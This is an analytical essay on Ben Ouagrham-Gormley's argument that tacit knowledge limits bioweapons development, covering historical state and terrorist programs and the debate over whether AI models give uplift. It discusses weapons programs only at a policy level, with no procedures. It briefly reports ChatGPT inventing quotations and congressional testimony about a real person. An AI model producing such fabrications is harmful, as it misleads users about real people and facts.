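# Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's tacit knowledge thesis and the debate over AI and bioweapons

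## What does Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argue about bioweapons and tacit knowledge?

A biological weapon uses a living organism, or a toxin from one, to kill or injure people. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons. The fear that a state or a terrorist group will build one anyway rests largely on the assumption that anyone who obtains dangerous microbes, laboratory equipment and the science published in journals can make a weapon. The microbes occur in nature, and suppliers sell the equipment openly because it has civilian uses.

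Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the difficult part of making a bioweapon is knowing what to do with the ingredients. She is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia and deputy director of its biodefense program. She trained in Paris as a development economist, worked for a decade at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, and for two years directed research at the Kazakhstan office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. She makes the argument mainly in an article in the journal *International Security*, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), and a book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Cornell University Press, 2014). A short summary by George Mason University (2024) extends the conclusion to artificial intelligence, on the ground that new tools require new expertise.

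The book compares the weapons programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. For the US and Soviet programs, the two largest, she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. The notes to a later article, *Dual-Use Research and the Myth of Easy Replication* (2013), date her first interviews to as early as 2006. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explained that she and a colleague talked to technicians, managers and administrators as well as biologists. This range of interviewees shaped the findings, because technicians and administrators see failures that a lead scientist may never hear about.

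In one interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could build a particular weapon, and he answered that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the work from beginning to end. At each stage he added something the terrorists would have to know or a specialist they would have to find, and he finished by conceding that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists did the same. The interviews are suggestive, but they don't show how long an outsider would take to learn what the scientists listed, and people who spent their careers acquiring a skill have some reason to think it hard.

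### The three misconceptions

The view she opposes was close to official doctrine in Washington. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack, most likely biological, by 2013. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, the physician Adalja (2015) recalls presenting the "standard narrative" behind that prediction countless times in his lectures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces that narrative to three mistakes.

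One mistake is to reason from nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, costly and distinctive plants, so analysts learned to measure a nuclear program by its materials. When they apply the same measure to biology, they find no comparable obstacle and conclude that biological weapons are easy to make. But later steps can be hard even when the materials are easy to get. In the podcast, she adds that the mistake has lasted because the United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, leaving no working expert with the standing to correct officials who have repeated the claim since the 1980s.

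Another mistake is to assume that knowledge flows freely, so that a published paper contains everything a reader needs to repeat the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, give an example from the J. Craig Venter Institute, which announced in 2010 that it had made a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. The published article spends two sentences on difficulties with one stage, but interviews with the team revealed two years of failure at that stage, so discouraging that the scientist in charge asked to move to another project. *Restricted Science* also cites the drug company Amgen, which failed to reproduce 89 percent of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. The Amgen figure is weaker evidence than the Venter example, because some of those findings may have been false and therefore impossible to reproduce at any level of skill.

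The remaining mistake is the de-skilling narrative, the belief that each new technology further reduces the need for expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds it behind talk of a "biotechnology revolution", along with the belief that a machine is a black box that anyone can operate regardless of training. But the weapons analyst Tucker, in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, describes a school of scholars who think de-skilling is real and will eventually prevail. They can point to genetic-engineering techniques that were once confined to elite laboratories and that advanced high school students now perform. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr called synthetic biology "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" in bioengineering.

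Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a machine usually automates one part of a task and creates new problems elsewhere. A user without background knowledge cannot tell whether the machine or his own handling caused a failure. Techniques do get easier, and I doubt that either side would deny the other's examples, so the disagreement is about how far de-skilling extends through a long process. By Tucker's own account, it had reached only a few elements of that process when he wrote.

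### From living organisms to tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument starts from a difference between nuclear and biological materials. Uranium behaves the same way in wet weather as in dry, but microbes evolve, acquire new properties, and respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them. No set of instructions can cover all of this, so the people working with them proceed by trial and error.

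Trial and error produces two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down or say, such as a protocol, a formula or a design. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain through practice and find hard or impossible to put into words. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into two further kinds, in a passage that Philip Egert quotes in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). People could put the first kind into words, but they don't know that it matters, so others learn of it only through direct contact with them. The second kind cannot be put into words, and passing it on takes long collaboration.

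In another example from the Venter Institute, a researcher sat beside the team's expert and carried out the same procedure in parallel, with the same reagents. The expert got about 2,000 successes and the researcher got 20, though he thought he was doing exactly what she did. This is only one comparison, but it isolates skill better than most of the stories in this literature because the written method, the materials and the room were the same, or nearly so.

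Large projects also produce communal knowledge, which is spread across a team so that no single member has all of it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their services abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but her interviews changed her mind about some of the institutes. She concluded that where teams held the important knowledge, keeping them together and working on familiar organisms preserved their weapons expertise.

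Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge is hard to transfer. People acquire it by working side by side, typically over many months. Much of it concerns a single organism, so a group that fails with one and switches to another has to start again from nearly the beginning. It fades when people stop practicing or retire. It is also tied to the place where it was learned. In her best-known example, a visiting researcher from Belgium learned a technique at a virology laboratory in New York but could not make it work back home. She says in the podcast that he stayed about a year, while she and Fye give six months; both accounts draw on the work of her frequent collaborator Kathleen Vogel.

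The scientists suspected that he had failed because of some difference in local conditions that nobody had measured. If they were right, he was missing a fact about the place, which could in principle be found and written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley nonetheless counts such facts as local knowledge, and she could reply that finding the hidden difference itself takes an expert. Still, the example better supports the claim that know-how is hard to move than the claim that it is impossible to record.

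She illustrates the same distinction with a story from Collins. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the numbers. In the 1990s a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory his method, which depended on how he greased a thread. The technique can be described in one sentence, but the British team needed about a year to match his results. She also draws a lesson about trust, which is that people persist through repeated failure when they have seen somebody succeed.

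How much a person can learn from any of this depends on what they know already, which she calls absorptive capacity. The book sorts people into three levels:

- A novice has a general education in the discipline and no specific or practical expertise.
- A sub-expert has specialist training, in virology for instance, but no experience of weapons work.
- An expert has practical expertise that applies directly to weapons work.

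A person's level of expertise depends on the task. An expert on one organism may have to learn in much the same way as a sub-expert when working with another. So anyone who says that a document or tool "helps" make a weapon should specify whom it helps.

### Where the idea comes from

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" and argued that science depends on skills and standards that scientists cannot fully state. Collins applied the idea to laboratory work in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser and found that none of them succeeded using written sources alone.

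Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons in 1995, in an article on nuclear design in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. So the materials-first model is incomplete even for nuclear weapons, which it was made for. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts this, but she thinks biology is special because its material is unpredictable and it calls for many different kinds of expertise.

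Vogel had already extended this work to biology. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that its work depended on more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. In *Framing biosecurity*, Vogel (2008) then challenged how policymakers talked about a "biotech revolution". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main addition is a theory of organizations.

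### The organizational half of the argument

If tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, anything that keeps them apart or makes them distrust one another will hold a program back. Two programs with equally good scientists can therefore get very different results. Short summaries of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work tend to leave this out.

Some of the factors she examines are internal to a program. The program's structure determines whether people work near each other and can move between units. This matters most in scale-up and weaponization, the later stages when a program produces larger quantities and turns the product into a working weapon, because problems at those stages often have to go back to the teams that did the earlier work. Management determines whether specialists from different fields develop a shared technical language, and what happens to people who report failures.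 Where managers punish failure, staff hide it or fabricate results. Trust is also important, because people rarely act on findings from colleagues they do not believe.

Other factors come from outside the program. Political leaders can neglect it, or interfere by setting impossible goals and replacing competent people with politically reliable ones. When funding is unsteady, projects stop and start, and teams lose what they had learned. Location affects the materials as well as the distance between colleagues. Foreign help is useful only if the recipient can absorb it. In her telling, Libya bought centrifuge technology on the black market to enrich uranium, but left it in the crates because it had nobody who knew how to use it.

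In her reply to the reviewers, which closes the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, she insists that these factors act together, with an effect greater than their sum. One reviewer, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, had wanted a table comparing all five programs on every factor. She answered that a table risked oversimplifying. That may be true, but without one it is hard to tell which result would have counted against the theory, because with this many interacting factors and only five cases, one can explain almost any outcome after the fact.

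Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes it harder for tacit knowledge to spread within a weapons program. To avoid detection, a covert program divides its work into compartments and limits what each person knows, so someone with a problem may not know that a colleague two buildings away has solved it. The program also picks people for loyalty, sometimes at the expense of competence, and incompetent managers have a further motive for secrecy because it hides their failures. These measures are sensible precautions, but each makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on. She therefore defends the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no inspectors. Critics complain that the ban drives programs underground, where they are harder to detect. She agrees that it does, but thinks the secrecy also makes the programs less effective.

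### Three claims to keep apart

People often cite the thesis as a single proposition, that tacit knowledge prevents bioterrorism. It contains at least three, and they need different evidence.

**Documents alone are not enough to make a bioweapon.** This is the most modest claim and the best supported, with evidence from both the laboratory studies and weapons history. It applies to people who have only the documents. We can infer little from it about a trained biologist who has a working laboratory and time to repeat failed experiments.

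**The claim that expertise is the greatest barrier** to bioweapons is much stronger than the claim that expertise is hard to get. To establish it, one must also show that materials, money and motive stop fewer people. The claim also depends on what counts as success, which another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, complained that the book never properly defines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied by citing a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can produce "mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination". The thesis therefore excludes a cult's deliberate food poisonings in Oregon in 1984, and it offers limited reassurance about small attacks.

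**Secrecy makes expertise harder to build.** This claim about organizations applies most to a large program that must train and coordinate its people while hiding, and less to a few people who are already skilled and trust each other. Still, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argue, in Tucker's account, that even a recruited team of first-rate scientists would have to adapt the technology to a new setting.

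None of the three says that biological weapons are impossible. Montgomery suggested, half seriously, that if the weapons are so difficult to make, governments might let their enemies waste effort on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley flatly rejected the idea. She wrote that such weapons are "not unfeasible", since the United States and the Soviet Union both produced them, and that what cannot be done in one setting may be possible in another.

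## Do the histories of past weapons programs support the thesis?

The best historical test of the claim about documents comes from the Soviet Union. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and handed production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the plant received about 400 pages of documentation and a sample of the agent. Its staff tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. They then asked the designers to come and work beside them, and still needed three more years. The weapon they finally made differed from the institute's design.

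Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* identifies two problems at the plant. First, its staff lacked knowledge that the documents did not contain, and the visitors supplied it. Then everyone had to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, its staff's skills and its local conditions, which took the three further years. She says that, similarly, another site received extensive protocols and samples for a Soviet smallpox weapon but could not produce it until the weapon's developers came to help.

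This is strong evidence about the limits of documents. The Stepnogorsk team had state funding, an industrial plant, a sample, and instructions from colleagues who wanted them to succeed. If they couldn't work from 400 pages, an outsider with only a journal article is in a much worse position.

The five years are harder to interpret because part of the job at Stepnogorsk seems to have been new work. In the interview she says such transfers were for production "or to develop the production process", and in her reply to the reviewers of her book she says that the anthrax weapon was still under development in 1979 and that its production process was completed only at Stepnogorsk, in the early 1980s. So some of the delay probably came from engineering that nobody had done before, rather than from the plant lacking skills that the designers had. Nobody knows how long the staff would have needed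 on their own, either, because they stopped trying alone after two years.

The goal matters too, because Stepnogorsk was producing for a superpower's armed forces, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the problems are worst during scale-up. A group that wanted a smaller, cruder weapon would avoid some of those problems but still face others, and the case doesn't show how hard those are.

Her other Soviet example is the staff of the Vector institute. The Soviet government created the institute in the 1970s, recruited its staff from the local university in Novosibirsk, and put a famous smallpox expert in charge. The recruits were excellent virologists who had never done weapons work, which makes them sub-experts in her scheme. They spent their first five years learning it from weapons scientists at another Russian facility, and she suspects it would have taken much longer without these teachers.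 But five years is how long it took to get a whole institute working, including learning to handle agents under unfamiliar safety conditions, so we can't infer from this how long a single virologist would need.

### Five programs side by side

The durations and costs below come from her book. The table runs from the most expensive program to the cheapest.

| Program | Duration and cost | Expertise at the start | Organization | Outcome |
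|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years; $35 billion | Strong national research base | Isolated units under party and secret-police oversight | Several working weapons, none based on engineered agents |
| United States | 27 years; $700 million | Leading university scientists, new to weapons work | Fairly open after the early years; about a dozen agencies involved in decisions | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military |
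| Iraq | 20 years; over $80 million in the last five | Mostly sub-experts, from unrelated specialties | About 100 people; loyalists replaced competent scientists | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years; over $30 million | Mostly sub-experts | Free of outside control; the director exploited it for personal gain | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years; about $10 million | Novices | Interference from the leader; punishment for failure | Failure at every stage |

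Other sources support the durations reasonably well. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, write that the Soviet program lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, dates Aum's weapons work to 1990–1995. The length of the U.S. program depends on which start date is used. Nolan (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a favorable review of the book, notes that feasibility studies began in 1941 and offensive work only in the fall of 1943, and President Nixon ended the program in 1969. The cost figures are less precise, and the Iraqi figure covers only a quarter of that program's duration.

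The table is a problem for the thesis because the programs with more money also tended to start with more expertise and get better results. The same table could be used to argue that budgets decide everything.

The comparison between the American and Soviet programs helps Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis most. In her reply to the reviewers, published by Eden and colleagues, she asks why the Soviet program had achieved only about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite a 20-year head start, and why two more decades of lavish funding produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent. Comparing the programs' total costs would exaggerate the contrast, because the Soviet program expanded enormously after the Americans had quit.

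Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the Soviet program's shortcomings to how it was organized. Stalin and his scientific protégé Trofim Lysenko got rid of many competent scientists. Later the secret police, the Communist Party and the official trade unions kept representatives in every facility. Some scientists told her that they had followed orders they knew would fail, and others falsified results. She credits what the program did achieve to good facility directors who sometimes got around these obstacles, but the rest of the program rarely learned from them.

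The American program had a different weakness, unsteady funding, and its projects started and stopped. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it had nobody like Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project and kept politicians committed to it. The program could call on scientists from MIT, Harvard and Cornell, and they could talk to outsiders, but veterans told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

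Poor appointments alone would have caused trouble in the smaller programs. Iraq began with some competent scientists, though they had the wrong specialties (one worked on cancer), and then replaced them with people loyal to the government. In South Africa, a dentist ran one of the facilities because the head of the program trusted him.

### Can the causes be separated?

Bad management, appointments based on loyalty, and lack of skill occurred together in Iraq and Aum, and to some extent in South Africa. With three such cases, nobody can say how much each contributed to the failures. The podcast host asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley what would happen if the next group had a better manager. She replied that none of these programs had suitable expertise to begin with, and that secrecy pushes even competent people to choose colleagues for loyalty. Her first point concedes the difficulty, because if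 every failed program lacked expertise from the start, the failures can't show what secrecy does to a group that has it.

Changes within a single program are better evidence, because the country and much of the staff stay the same. Nolan cites two examples from the book. The American program was highly secretive in its early years and had problems much like those the Soviet program had later. And when the Soviet government relaxed its restrictions so that scientists could talk more openly, their success rate improved. It did this only when it wanted an innovation or higher production, so those projects may well have received more money and attention at the same time. Still, these two episodes support the organizational half of the thesis better than any comparison between the Soviet and Iraqi programs.

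Hymans, in his review, draws the opposite conclusion from the Soviet evidence. He asks how the program accomplished anything if its structure was so bad. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from Moscow, while Iraq's hundred or so scientists had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this mistaken. She says that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that South Africa's failed despite complete freedom from political and military control. The South African example shows that freedom is not enough, but freedom could still have helped the Soviets, so Hymans's explanation remains possible.

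Aum Shinrikyo pursued both chemical and biological weapons, under the same leader and with the same need to hide. The cult made the nerve agent sarin and killed about a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological work failed. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied both efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), drawing on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference at the study's launch. He said that a person with the right training can make chemical weapons by following the recipe, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", as Global Security Newswire reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

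This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that living material demands more tacit knowledge. It also suggests that secrecy and a deranged leader do not by themselves stop a weapons program, since the cult managed to make one kind of weapon under those conditions. The organizational part of her argument therefore explains the result only in combination with the biological part.

Leitenberg, who has studied biological weapons for decades, adds a cause that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley plays down. He says Aum failed mainly because it never had a strain of the bacterium that could cause disease, and he lists incompetent staff second. He says much the same of al-Qaeda, which assigned its biological work to a former medical technician and paid a trained microbiologist to obtain equipment and a pathogen, without success. Both groups spent money on a biological weapon but failed to obtain a suitable pathogen,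 which is supposed to be the easy step. Better scientists might have obtained one, so lack of material and lack of skill are hard to separate here too. But the two cases fit poorly with the claim that expertise is the greatest barrier.

Leitenberg also describes an episode that supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis. The head of Aum's biological work boasted to two colleagues that he had mastered a difficult laboratory procedure in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher at a Japanese laboratory had failed at the same procedure for six months and had to go abroad for training. The episode shows both a lack of tacit knowledge and bad management, since he didn't have the skill and nobody in a position to check his work knew enough to doubt him.

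Aum may not be representative of other terrorist groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that its money and stable surroundings made it more like a state than like most terrorist groups, so a group on the run should do worse. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological program the most extensive non-state one yet discovered, and notes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Aum had six years, and we don't know whether it would have learned with twelve.

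The cases are also limited by their age, since all five programs had ended, at least officially, by the mid-1990s, before biologists had most of the tools they now use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats the Soviet disappointment with genetic engineering as a warning against expecting too much of new technology. Montgomery objects in his review that a program with so many problems is a poor test of what genetic engineering can do. He seems right, because she herself attributes the Soviet failure to mismanagement, and the more mismanagement was to blame, the less we can learn about the technology from the failure.

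### What counts as failure?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley titles her chapter on the American program "scientific progress, operational failure" and her chapter on the Soviet one "failed integration". Yet in her reply to the reviewers, she says both countries achieved "bioweapons status". They designed several types of biological bomb and tested them in the open air, regardless of how their generals judged the results. Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not get that far.

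All five programs disappointed relative to what each state hoped for or spent. But the two serious programs succeeded by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own definition of a working weapon, which is one that can cause mass casualties. Her definition is the standard that matters for terrorism, because terrorists don't have to meet a military's requirements.

Historians who approach the subject differently tend to rate the two large programs higher than her chapter titles suggest. Alex Spelling, a historian who reviewed the book, writes that one could challenge its account of small gains, depending on the method used. Cross and Carus write that the Soviet program is believed to have developed effective munitions. Citing Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the program, they add that so little is known about Soviet plans for using the weapons on the battlefield that the Soviets may never have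 had a doctrine. Without one, it is hard to say what goal the program failed to meet. They still agree with her broad ranking: only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have become able to spread biological agents on a large scale.

Hymans cites the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. He writes that tens of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing toward the city. He concludes that a weapon for killing civilians may be easier to make than one for the battlefield, where an army needs predictable effects and has to protect its own troops. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon, because somebody still has to process it, put it in a delivery system and test how it spreads.

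Her distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a program she considers badly run still held enough lethal material to kill dozens of people by mistake. The accident doesn't weaken her claim about who can reach that point, since a superpower needed decades to do so.

Hymans argues that South Africa's program succeeded in supplying the assassination weapons its leaders wanted, which death squads then used extensively. He grants that it probably could not have managed anything more ambitious, but adds that a program with more ambitious goals would have been structured differently. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree mostly about what counts as success. Her definition of a bioweapon excludes a poison for killing one person, but the program worked by the standards of the people who ordered it.

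### Perhaps few people have wanted them

Almost nobody has carried out a serious biological attack, even though the ingredients seem to be available. This supports the thesis, since the difficulty of such attacks would explain why they are rare, but a lack of interest would explain it too.

Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organized programs since 1900, and never more than ten at a time. Most of these programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons. Cross and Carus think governments made little effort because they saw little military use for the weapons, so this record doesn't prove that the weapons are hard to make. In their view, low usefulness also explains the record better than the moral taboo does. The only large-scale use they find is Japan's, against China in the Second World War. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's five cases don't include Japan's program,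 which is a gap in a theory about what makes programs succeed.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports a similar view from biosecurity practitioners she interviewed, who told her that biological weapons are hard to make and also bad weapons. They said an attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and a bomb or a gun will serve almost any purpose better. Philip Egert made this point in his review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, and she accepted it as worth studying.

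The two explanations overlap because living organisms behave unpredictably, which makes them both hard to turn into weapons and unattractive to anyone who needs a reliable result. Interest also depends on how difficult the weapons seem to make. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying how simply such weapons could be produced. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes him to argue that alarming talk about these weapons encourages people to try to make them.

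But the explanations differ on how much the absence of attacks shows. It would be strong evidence of a barrier if hundreds of groups had tried and failed, but it is weak evidence of how a determined and capable person would do if hardly anyone tried. Terrorists are known to have attempted to cause mass casualties with biological weapons so rarely that most of the evidence comes from Aum and al-Qaeda, and both groups were inept.

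### The 2001 anthrax letters

A small-scale attack did succeed in the fall of 2001, when letters containing anthrax reached news organizations and members of the US Congress and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. Leitenberg accepts that conclusion and describes the scientist as an extremely highly trained researcher. He considers the case extremely important for judging what to expect, and complains that few analysts mention it when they discuss terrorists.

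Olvera counts the anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. If the FBI identified the right man, the letters support the claim that expertise matters, because he was an expert in almost the fullest sense of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's term. But his job also gave him a laboratory and the pathogen, so the case cannot show which of his advantages mattered most.

The case fits the rest of her theory less well. No one has identified a team that helped him, so he apparently had no communal knowledge to assemble, no colleagues to mistrust and no loyalists to appoint. The harm secrecy does to a weapons program, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses in her 2012 article, hardly affects a man working alone who has already learned what he needs in a legal job. However, the letters would not meet her definition of a working weapon, and nothing in the case shows that one person could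 have made a weapon that did.

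## Does the thesis still hold when people can use AI?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks her thesis still holds. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, answers questions and follows instructions in words. In her view, weapon makers don't lack written information, since the staff at Stepnogorsk had 400 pages of it and still failed. Her fullest statement on AI is the article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. It seems to date from the late summer of 2026, because her program's newsletter, Pandora Report, announced it as new on September 4 in *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026).

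Her argument implies that untrained users, who most need a model's help, are the least able to check it. They will not notice a serious error in the instructions, and even if there is none, they will lack the hand skills to follow the instructions and the judgment to adapt them to their own equipment, supplies and water. Her point about skills and judgment would hold even if models stopped making mistakes, whereas many critics of AI object only to the mistakes.

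She illustrates the first half in the Hear This Idea interview. A nuclear weapons expert asked ChatGPT about his own career and got a plausible account with invented quotations and testimony to Congress he never gave. He caught the errors because he was the subject. This part of her case depends on how good the models are, and they are improving. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave beginners wrong advice. That fits her point about checking, but it also means that the beginners lacked more than tacit knowledge, and better models could remove some of the difficulty.

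She supports the second half with a story about the atomic bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs passed an American design to the Soviet Union, and the Soviets dropped their own design to save time. They then had to check the American one, and ended up redoing the calculations and laboratory work they had hoped to skip. Libya, which got a bomb design from a black-market network decades later, had nobody who could begin such checks. The Soviet case shows that checking takes a lot of work even for brilliant physicists. But because the design came from a program that had built a bomb, the Soviets also knew it could work, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own account of trust, people persist longer when they know that.

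Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has fewer doubts about AI's value to trained biologists than to novices, which follows from her idea of absorptive capacity. Experts can interpret a model's output, and she accepts that AI tools may help them diagnose problems in their experiments, although they still have to test every suggestion in the laboratory.

### New tools and new problems

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees AI as the latest technology in the de-skilling narrative, after synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. She answers the claim about AI as she did those about the earlier tools, and in the interview she gives examples of the new problems that tools bring. A former student of hers studied a machine that biologists use every day to copy DNA, and found that it automates only one step, the temperature changes. She also points to online forums about commercial laboratory kits,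 where one scientist explains how he solved a problem with a kit and another tries the same solution without success.

She applies the same reasoning to AI that designs molecules. Researchers at a drug company set their software to look for chemical weapons instead of medicines, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that they had not made any of them and did not know whether anyone could. Drug companies see promising ideas fail at every stage, sometimes after 15 years of work. In her chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, she makes the same point about biological design tools, AI systems that learn from biological data and can propose new proteins. Users need specialist knowledge to work with these tools and a laboratory to test their proposals.

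Her favorite precedent is CRISPR. When it appeared, people predicted designer babies, super soldiers and new weapons, but ten years later scientists were still learning how the system worked. She complains that discussion of every new technology jumps from zero to 100 percent, when analysts should ask whether it helps by nothing, half a percent or ten percent. She agrees that ten percent would be a lot.

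The comparison is useful against people who expect sudden change, but its result depends on which technology one picks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposed a study of old predictions and gave nuclear-powered cars and watches as examples of failed ones. The podcast host answered with solar panels, whose prices kept falling faster than official forecasters expected. He also suggested that her examples show that new tools take time to spread, not that they never get around the barrier. She did not really dispute this, and said she could not claim that AI would never help anyone produce a bioweapon. She said the answer depended on who was using it and where.

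The host then asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley what technology would worry her, and suggested an automated assistant that looks at a dish of cells and tells the user whether they are healthy. She doubted that anyone could build tacit knowledge into a machine in this way, and thought a human would always have to be involved at some stage. Her reason, given in her chapter, is that what scientists mean when they say cells "look happy" changes with the experiment, and people learn it by looking at many cells. She would worry about a technology that made organisms predictable, so that they kept their properties during handling and after release. Even that would remove only one obstacle, she said, though a major one.

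One of her two answers is stronger than the other. Predictable organisms would undercut the premise of her theory, so it makes sense that they would change her mind. Her doubt about the assistant is a forecast about what machines can learn to recognize, and her histories of weapons programs contain little evidence on that. The host later asked whether models could pick up unwritten know-how from the detailed notebooks that scientists now post online. She talked about ChatGPT's fabrications and the quality of its data, which left his question largely unanswered.

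### Borrowed versions of the argument

People who doubt that AI provides much uplift over other resources, such as the internet, often sound like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, but they tend to use only part of her theory. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* presents know-how as the missing factor in assessments of AI and biological risk. Each step of the work may be easy to understand, but it takes dozens of small judgments that people learn through repetition and from mentors. Someone in an improvised laboratory would often not realize what he didn't know, and might need weeks to find out why his cultures had died. This argument is about one worker's manual skill and judgment, and it would apply equally to a well-run, open laboratory and a secret one.

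Arnold and Mauroni (2026), who have long experience of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, reach a similar conclusion in *Possible Is Not Plausible* without discussing tacit knowledge or mentioning Ben Ouagrham-Gormley or Vogel. They complain that imagined AI-enabled attacks get attention that should go to real ones, such as Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine. They allow that worries about AI "may be valid" but ask for a proper threat assessment before those worries draw attention away from existing threats. They agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on policy, but their argument is about evidence and priorities and would stand even if laboratory skills were easy to learn, so it doesn't support her explanation.

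Neither of these arguments needs the organizational half of her theory, because the public debate is mostly about a lone person with a chatbot, for whom problems of management and trust within a team don't arise. To bring organization back in, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has to argue that one person is not enough, and she does so in the Georgetown article. She writes that individuals, teams and an organization's working habits are all "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge. No single person can have all of this knowledge, she says, and all of it is necessary to repeat past work or adapt it to a new purpose.

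This very strong claim fits Stepnogorsk, where even experienced staff needed the designers beside them. It fits less well with ordinary science, where one researcher can often repeat a published experiment after enough attempts. The claim would be more convincing if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said how much of each kind of knowledge a given task requires.

### Can know-how be put into words?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organization, make the most direct attack on the thesis. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, explains their reasoning. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that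 people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and argue that a model could describe what each one requires.

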